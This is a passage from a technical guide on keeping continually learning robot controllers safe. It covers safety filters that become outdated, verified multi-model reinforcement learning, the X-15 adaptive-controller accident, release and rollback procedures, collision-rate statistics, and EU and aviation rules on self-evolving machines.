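Adding a penalty to the reward may be enough for problems such as tyre wear. Where the load could fall, the control logic should enforce a hard limit on lateral acceleration, v²/r. After any change to the reward, engineers have to recalculate the rewards in the replay buffer. Otherwise, the critic will keep learning from old rewards that favour fast corners.

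### When the control logic becomes wrong

A fixed safety filter keeps its code, but the facts behind its numbers can change. The delivery robot's stopping limit, 1.2125 metres at a speed of 1.5 metres per second, assumes braking at 2 metres per second squared. Suppose a thin film of water halves the available braking to 1, a milder loss than in the earlier wet-floor examples. The robot now needs

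0.5 + 0.15 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.775 metres

If an obstacle comes into view 1.3 metres away, the old check still passes because its threshold is 1.2125 metres. Even if the robot brakes at once, it travels 0.15 metres before the brakes take hold and another 1.125 metres while braking. It stops 0.025 metres from the obstacle, although the required clearance is 0.5 metres. If it brakes only when the old check fails, at 1.2125 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 0.35 metres per second.

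The filter records no extra interventions before this happens, because its calculations show nothing abnormal. A policy that has come to depend on the filter increases the danger, since it may keep proposing full speed until the filter intervenes. Further learning doesn't correct the filter, even if the policy learns to slow down on wet floors.

Ordinary stops may not reveal the loss of grip. A gentle stop at 0.8 metres per second squared looks the same on both floors because it needs less grip than either provides. To detect the loss, the robot has to brake hard, which it can do safely at low speed in an empty space. From 0.5 metres per second, it stops in 6 centimetres if the floor allows a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and in 12.5 centimetres if the floor allows only 1. A robot could run this test at the start of each shift and after cleaning. But the floor may be dry where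 the robot tests it and slippery elsewhere, so the robot still needs a cautious limit.

### Updating the model and its proof together

The simplest way to handle uncertain braking is to always assume the worst case. If it assumed braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot could travel at only 0.85 metres per second with 1.3 metres of free space, compared with 1.6 metres per second on a floor known to be dry.

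A method from 2019 recovers some of that speed. Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several possible models of the machine. Each comes with a control rule and a computer-checked proof that the rule is safe if the model is accurate. The robot follows this cycle:

1. It considers only actions that every remaining model's control rule permits.
2. It takes one of them and observes the result.
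3. It discards any model that can't explain what happened.

Suppose the delivery robot begins with three models, in which it brakes at 2, 1 and 0.5 metres per second squared. With 1.3 metres of free space, its speed limit is 0.85 metres per second. If it makes a hard stop in less distance than the 0.5 model predicts, it can rule out that model and the limit rises to 1.17. If another stop rules out the 1 model, the limit rises to 1.6. The method can also favour actions that help distinguish between the models, such as the low-speed brake test, provided they are safe under all of them.

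Engineers create the models through *verification-preserving model updates*, which change the equations, the control rule and the proof together so that the new proof applies to the new model. One update replaces an unknown braking force with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance to the motion and widens the control rule's margin to match. A third makes a stationary obstacle move. Engineers usually make these changes before deployment because updating a proof takes a lot of computation.

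In a simulated test, a car followed another car while an unknown factor changed the effect of its accelerator and brakes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations. An earlier method designed for a single model had 204 crashes and earned less reward.

The guarantee requires one of the models to be accurate. If the real floor allows braking at only 0.3 metres per second squared, none of the three models covers it. The published algorithm has no protection against this case, because it permits an action if all remaining models permit it, and when no models remain, every action meets that condition. Anyone who implements it should add a rule that stops the robot when its observations contradict every model.

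The basic algorithm also never restores a discarded model. If a robot rules out a wet floor and someone mops later, it will be wrong. For tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the start of each stage. A delivery robot could do the same whenever it enters a new area or hasn't tested its brakes for half an hour. Sensor errors also need care, because one bad speed reading could eliminate the only accurate model.

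### The loss of an X-15

Engineers met some of these problems long before they used neural networks. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, flew to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at high altitude, so one of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. This controller continually adjusted its *gain*, which is how far it moved the surfaces in response to a given unwanted rotation.

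NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that raised its gain until the aircraft's controls were about to start oscillating, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It didn't need an accurate aerodynamic model. Pilots used it on 65 flights, and it handled the return to the atmosphere better than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s.

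The adjustment depended on measuring that small oscillation. Electrical noise, turbulence or large pilot commands could make the controller lower the gain when it shouldn't. It was more dangerous when a large, slow command saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, because the gain would then rise too far. The surfaces started to swing, reached their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second, and could no longer follow the controller's commands. From that point the oscillation sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one direction could remove control in the other.

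On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, an experiment in a wingtip pod began to produce electrical arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on and the pitch and roll dampers disconnected. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break apart 17 seconds after that.

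The sources agree that the adaptive controller contributed to the loss but didn't start the emergency. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* also traces the start to an electrical fault in an experiment. The 1971 report and Barshi and colleagues both treat the MH-96's behaviour after the spin as part of the cause, but they differ slightly on how the aircraft broke up. The report attributes the breakup to the aircraft's own swings, which continued because the saturated controller could no longer damp them. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destructive loads to the rapid movement of the control surfaces.

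Other failures allowed the controller to do this damage. Managers hadn't required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground staff kept telling Adams that the flight looked good despite signs of trouble. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he could very likely have recovered if ground staff had aborted the mission early. They also think the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

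The accident shows the danger of an adjustment rule that relies on a signal other faults can corrupt or hide. It isn't direct evidence about training a navigation network, because the MH-96 adjusted a few gains many times a second. A robot should automatically suspend learning when a sensor fails, its motors reach their limits or its power supply becomes unstable, because a person dealing with the emergency may not remember to do it.

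### Instability from dynamics the model leaves out

Later adaptive controllers had the stability proofs mentioned earlier, but these hold only if the machine fits the assumed model. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what can happen when it doesn't. In their main example, the controller's design treated the simulated machine as a simple system that responds gradually to a command, and left out a faster internal motion.

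The controllers they studied adjust each parameter k at a rate proportional to a measured signal w times the tracking error e:

dk/dt = w · e

Suppose a small vibration appears in both w and e, so that w = c·sin(ωt) and e = a·sin(ωt). Their product is never negative and averages ac/2, so the parameter keeps growing, although changing it can't remove the vibration. With a = c = 0.2, it grows by 0.02 per second, or 72 per hour. For comparison, the parameters in Rohrs and colleagues' simulations started at about 1 in size. Halving the vibration halves both a and c, which cuts the drift to a quarter of its rate but doesn't stop it.

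In one simulation, the command stayed constant and a disturbance of about 1.3 cycles per second entered the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation while one parameter drifted until the whole system became unstable. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the delay through the system made the controller's corrections push in the wrong direction, and the oscillation itself grew.

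Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers couldn't use these algorithms with confidence, because every real machine has some unmodelled motion and persistent disturbance. Researchers have since developed more robust designs, but a later thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes practical stability margins for adaptive systems as a problem that had remained open.

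The mathematics doesn't apply directly to an actor and a critic, but their weights could drift in a similar way. If a misaligned camera makes the robot appear five centimetres off course wherever it drives, the learner may keep changing the weights in response to an error that no steering command can remove. Engineers should therefore monitor how far the weights have moved from a tested version, even when the robot seems to drive normally. They can also limit that distance and suspend updates when the remaining error is no larger than the sensor's known inaccuracy.

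### Signs, checks and responses

| Failure | Visible sign | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Hard interventions when an old condition returns | Replay observations from every known condition | Slow down, and add old records to each training batch |
| Loss of plasticity | New conditions stay difficult despite plenty of data | Time a copy of the network on a fixed learning exercise | Reset dead units, or retrain an earlier network |
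| Missing data | No recent visits to an area | Map visits by area and condition | Send the robot through slowly under supervision |
| Hazard missing from the reward | Reward rises while another measurement worsens | Track peak values that the reward leaves out | Add a hard limit and recalculate stored rewards |
| Outdated control logic | Longer stops without more interventions | Brake hard at low speed after cleaning or a change of load | Assume weaker braking, and stop if no model fits |
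| Unstable adaptation | Growing oscillation, or drifting weights behind steady behaviour | Monitor motor limits and distance from the tested weights | Suspend updates and switch to a fixed controller |

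## Deciding whether an updated policy may stay in service

A policy that keeps learning produces new weights every few minutes or hours, and someone has to decide which of them may control a robot near the public. Many of the warning signs described above appear only once a bad update is in use. A release procedure can catch some of these signs earlier by giving each candidate more control of the robot only as evidence about it grows.

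### From candidate to full service

The team first freezes a candidate by copying the policy's weights and testing only that copy, while training can continue elsewhere. The team gives the copy a version number and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Before testing, the team also writes down the pass mark for each later step, because people tend to choose one that fits a score they have already seen.

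Silveira, Marshall and Givigi (2025), in *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describe a similar sequence for training policies, from a simple simulation to a detailed one and then to the real robot. A policy that fails a stage goes back for more training. They allow either a numerical pass criterion or an experienced engineer's judgement. A numerical criterion is safer for a robot that works around people, because a team that is late with a release may be tempted to judge generously.

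Engineers then run the replay comparison described earlier on the candidate, using recorded observations from past collisions, near misses and hard interventions. They have to keep some of these recordings out of the training data, or the candidate may pass because it has learned those particular scenes.

A recording stays the same whatever the candidate does, so the next step is simulation. Engineers can make the floor more slippery until the robot fails, run both versions through the same scenes, and switch off the safety filter to see how much the candidate depends on it.

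Next, the candidate runs on the real robot while the previous version drives. The candidate receives live sensor data and computes commands, which the robot records but doesn't carry out. This reveals slow computation and strange commands in the robot's current surroundings, but not errors that build up over a drive. For example, if the candidate steers one degree too far left, each command looks harmless because the previous version keeps the robot in the middle of the corridor. If the candidate were driving and didn't correct itself, the robot would be 17 centimetres off course after ten metres.

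The candidate policy then drives the robot in a restricted area, such as one corridor outside visiting hours, with staff watching and a lower speed cap in the control logic. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 metres per second. Trips without incident at the lower speed are weak evidence about the higher speed, so the team should raise the cap in stages as well.

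During this release, the robot picks a version at random for each trip, so that a quiet week doesn't skew the comparison. If the candidate reaches every pass mark, the team widens the area where it operates. If the results are good but too few, the team keeps the area the same. The robot should return to the previous version automatically after any contact with a person, any breach of a hard constraint, or any result beyond a preset threshold. Rollback is too slow for an emergency during a trip, so the backup controller first brings the robot to a safe stop.

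| Step | What to record | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Fingerprint, training data used, optimiser state, filter version | The copy doesn't reproduce the original's commands |
| Replay hazards | Every proposed action and the size of each correction | Larger or more frequent corrections near people |
| Simulate | Simulator version, random seeds, results with the filter on and off | Failure in a scene that the previous version handles |
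| Run without authority | Both versions' commands and computing times | Late or implausible commands |
| Restricted release | Area, floor, load, speed cap, interventions | Contact with a person or a broken limit |
| Compare versions | The version used on each trip, and how busy the area was | More interventions, or worse peak measurements |
| Widen, hold or roll back | The decision, the evidence and who made it | A result outside the range seen so far |

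### How Boston Dynamics tested a learned walking policy

Boston Dynamics followed several of these steps when it added a learned policy to the walking software of its four-legged robot, Spot. The existing software compared dozens of possible step sequences in less than a millisecond, and the robot fell on average only once in hundreds of hours. A replacement therefore had to improve on a good system without performing worse in other respects.

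The company trained the policy in more than a million simulations and then compared it with the existing system. In one kind of test, engineers lowered the friction to find the most slippery floor the robot could cross reliably. The policy had to do better in specific scenarios and no worse in hundreds of others. The company then ran it on an internal fleet that operates day and night, for more than 2,000 hours a week in total, on stairs and various floors and in simulated weather. When a robot fell, engineers recreated the fall in simulation if they could, and added it to either the training set or the evaluation set. Customers received the policy after it had run for thousands of hours in simulation and on real robots.

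A fleet of this size can measure common failures quickly. If falls happen once every 300 hours on average, 2,000 hours of operation a week produce about seven falls. In three weeks, the fleet would have about 20 falls, compared with ten for a policy with half the fall rate. But to show that a rarer failure happens less than once in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have to run for almost three years without one.

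Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, but it gives no fall rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't judge the size of the improvement. The company retrains the policy periodically and sends customers' robots only finished versions, in software updates.

### Restoring more than the weights

If the team restores only the weights after a bad update, the fault can return. The *optimiser*, the program that changes the weights, often keeps a running record of recent changes, called momentum. Suppose the bad update moved a weight by 0.01, and the optimiser carries 90% of each change into the next step. Unless the team also restores the optimiser, the next steps will move the restored weight by 0.009, then 0.0081, and so on, for a total of 0.09, even if the new data alone would not change it.

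The replay buffer can cause the same problem more slowly. If the policy learned from a faulty bumper sensor that touching people carries no penalty, it will relearn this when it trains on those records again. The team should restore the buffer from before the fault and store the newer records separately for investigation, excluded from training. The team must also restore the earlier critic and its slow-changing copy, because a critic trained on the faulty records would push the restored actor in the same direction as before.

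Filter settings belong with the weights because engineers tested the two together. Suppose version 13 came with a looser filter because it braked earlier than version 12. Restoring version 12 while keeping the looser filter would create an untested combination with less protection than version 12 needs.

The exception is when engineers tightened the filter because they discovered that the floor was more slippery than they had assumed. Restoring the old settings would then be dangerous, so they should keep the tighter filter and treat the old weights with the new settings as another candidate. The robot can wait at its charging station in the meantime.

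A team should rehearse a rollback before it needs one. To do this, the team restores an earlier version of the policy on a stationary robot, feeds it stored observations and checks that its commands match those recorded when that version was in service.

### What a run of clean trips proves

Suppose each trip has the same chance p of a collision, and the trips are independent. The chance of n trips without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

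p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trips, p is 0.139. A robot that collides on 13.9% of its trips, or about one in seven, would still produce 20 clean ones 5% of the time. CogRun's 20 episodes without a collision therefore can't rule out a rate nearly that high. To find the number of trips needed for a given rate, we turn the formula round:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,994.2, so the robot needs 2,995 clean trips.

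| Trips without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate | Time for one robot at 40 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Half a day |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.5 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7.5 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 75 days |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | About two years |

One collision raises the required number of trips from 2,995 to about 4,740. The team can't restart the count after each collision, because even a robot that collides once in 1,000 trips will eventually make 2,995 clean trips in a row by luck.

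The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent and resemble those in service. Twenty trips down an empty corridor in one night share the same floor, lighting and lack of people, so they may provide little more evidence about a busy morning than one trip would. Ten robots can finish 2,995 trips in about a week, but if the week is dry, those trips won't have tested the policy on wet floors.

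Comparing two versions by their collisions takes even longer. Suppose the old version collides on one trip in 1,000 and the new one on two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test, the team would need about 18,500 trips with each version and should expect around 55 collisions in total. The team would do better to compare a more frequent and less harmful event, such as hard interventions. If these occur on 5% of the old version's trips and 10% of the new one's, about 340 trips with each are enough for the same test. The team must then assume that more interventions mean more danger, which is usually reasonable if both versions face the same conditions and use the same filter.

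Testing alone can't show that the most critical systems meet the failure rates expected of them. Hobbs and colleagues give the threshold in commercial aviation for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one aircraft. The rest of the evidence has to come from analysing the system, and a fixed filter is much easier to analyse than a neural network.

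### When the policy changes between trips

The formula assumes repeated trials of one policy. If an update arrives after every trip, each trip tests a different policy with its own collision rate. The chance of a clean run is then

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This product is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average of the individual rates. So 2,995 clean trips still give an upper bound of 0.1% on the average rate of the versions that made those trips, but no bound on the rate of the version that the robot loads next.

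The last version in the run could be very dangerous even if no collisions were recorded. Suppose the first 2,994 versions never collide and the final one collides half the time. There is a 50% chance that the run records no collisions, in which case the robot would go into service with the worst policy it has had.

Freezing the weights solves this problem, but a team that tests many versions may still pass a bad one by chance. Suppose 20 candidates each collide once in 1,000 trips on average. Each has a 5% chance of making 2,995 clean trips, so the chance that at least one of them passes is 64%. A team that tests a new version every week therefore needs a stricter pass mark than one that tests once a year, and it should include rejected candidates when counting how many it has tested.

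### Evidence that carries over to the next version

Evidence about a filter can accumulate while the policy changes, as long as the filter stays the same. In the most useful tests, staff put a foam obstacle in the robot's path, a script instead of the policy commands full speed towards it, and staff check whether the filter keeps the required clearance. At two minutes a run, 2,995 runs take about 100 hours. If all succeed, the filter fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such commands, with 95% confidence, for the kinds of obstacle, floor and load tested.

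The team can then estimate a collision rate for each version by counting how often it proposes a dangerous command. If version 12 does so once in ten trips, the filter's bound implies at most one failure in 10,000 trips. If version 13 does so twice per trip, the bound implies at most one in 500. Replay and running without authority help the team measure the rate of dangerous proposals within days, so it doesn't need to wait for collisions.

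This works only if the new version's dangerous commands resemble those in the test. A policy that has learned to approach glass doors at an angle may expose a weakness that head-on test runs at foam blocks did not reveal. A mathematical proof that covers every proposed action avoids that problem. Both the test and the proof need renewing if someone changes the brakes, tyres or laser scanner.

### Approving each version or approving the process

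Some people want an authority to approve each frozen version, while others would approve the learning process together with its fixed limits. The American aerospace trade association AIA wants regulators to distinguish clearly between "learned" AI, which is fixed and deterministic after training, and "learning" AI, which adapts during operation. It expects the two to need different regulatory approaches and wants regulators to gain experience with lower-risk uses first. The same distinction supports approving each version, because testers can repeat a test on a fixed policy and, after an accident, investigators can run exactly the policy that was driving.

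Hobbs and colleagues present the case for relying on fixed limits. Engineers don't have to verify a filter again when the main controller changes, and the paper says such filters have become popular partly because people want to update complex software quickly without another costly verification. But it also warns that a filter is meant to add confidence in a system's safety and can't replace some confidence in the main controller.

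The disagreement is largely about whether the fixed limits cover every serious hazard. If a robot can hurt people only by driving into them, a reliable distance filter makes it much less important which version of the policy is running. But the robot in the earlier example could tip its load onto someone in a fast corner without breaking a distance limit. Approval of the process would have covered that update too, unless someone had already thought to limit sideways acceleration.

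Approving every version takes time, and the delay reduces safety. If the floor changes in October and a new version needs 75 days of trips before approval, the robot keeps using an unsuitable policy until the middle of December. Hirose and colleagues' robot received new weights about once a minute, too often for any authority to examine each version.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), suggests keeping the evidence up to date by storing the assumptions a learned component relies on, and the properties its output should have, in versioned records that change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. The proposal concerns large general-purpose models in vehicles, drones and robots. The paper still lists certification over a system's whole life as a research challenge, so there is no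 settled method yet for approving a learning process.

For a delivery robot, a combination seems best. The authority could approve a range of behaviour and let the team release any version that stays within it and passes every step above. For example, on 10,000 stored observations, a new version might have to propose speeds within 0.2 metres per second of the approved version's and need no additional corrections near people. Anything outside that range, and any change to the filter, would need its own approval. The team must compare each new version with the last approved version rather than the previous release, because weekly updates that each added 0.2 metres per second could raise the speed by a full metre per second in five weeks.

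### Binding law in the European Union

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, allows high-risk systems to go on learning after sale. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment (the formal check that a product meets the legal requirements) after a "substantial modification". Changes don't count as one if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. The article doesn't specify how precise the description must be. An assessor would learn much more from a range of behaviour like the one above than from a statement that the weights will change.

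*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

The same amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Article 43(4) isn't one of them. The manufacturer of a delivery robot that counts as machinery therefore can't rely on that article for its navigation policy and has to consult machinery law instead.

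That law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its own definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require certain new protective measures. Planned learning can therefore continue without counting as a substantial modification. However, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include any hazards, foreseeable when the machine goes on sale, that could arise from the intended evolution of its behaviour.

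Several requirements in the Regulation's Annex III affect the design of a learning robot directly:

| Requirement | Consequence for a learning robot |
|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, where this could be hazardous | The learner has no access to the filter's clearance or braking values |
| A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Fixed control logic enforces the permitted area |
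| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Staff can stop learning and restore an earlier version |
| Logs must cover the versions of safety software, for five years after each upload | Every filter version gets a dated record |
| Self-evolving machines must record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and keep them for one year | The robot stores what the filter decided and why |

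The last requirement takes little storage if the robot leaves camera images out of the records. At 20 decisions a second, eight hours a day and 200 bytes per decision, a year of records takes about 42 gigabytes.

The Regulation sets stricter procedures for safety components, and for systems embedded in machines, "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the consequence as compulsory third-party assessment. If a fixed filter keeps the robot away from people and the policy only chooses the route, the manufacturer can argue that the learned part doesn't perform a safety function and so falls outside these procedures. That argument would be much harder to make for a learned supervisor that sets the filter's distance weights, like the one Dawood and colleagues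 built.

The amendment requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Article 43(4) isn't among those articles, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification will probably remain the one that matters for robots.

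The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so most laboratory experiments do not have to meet these requirements. A trial in a café or a hospital corridor might not qualify for the exemption.

### Guidance and open questions

It isn't settled whether "self-evolving" includes a policy frozen after training. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it may, because the unpredictable behaviour comes from training, "regardless of whether that learning continues post-deployment". On that reading, a learned safety component would still need third-party assessment even if its weights were frozen. The Regulation's references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" seem to better fit machines that change in service, but Intertek's reading is plausible enough that manufacturers should plan for it.

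The Commission's official guide may resolve the question, although it won't be binding. According to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account of the work by the compliance firm IBF Solutions, an expert group endorsed the official guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026. One of them covers protection against corruption and parts of the rules on control systems, including the five-year logs. The chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished.

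Aviation regulators have addressed learning during operation more explicitly than most, though their rules don't govern delivery robots. The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for separate assurance methods for learned AI, whose algorithm stays under the designer's direct control, and learning AI, which adapts in operation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile". The roadmap is guidance, but the existing aircraft regulations are binding and require any system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard.

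The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the plan, which builds on a concept paper with guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the first proposal, which covers systems based on supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Neither the concept paper nor the proposals permit a manufacturer to let a controller keep learning in flight. In the United States, the FAA roadmap says that designers develop their own assurance methods and coordinate them with the regulator, so anyone seeking to certify such a controller there would first have to agree with the regulator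 on what counts as evidence.
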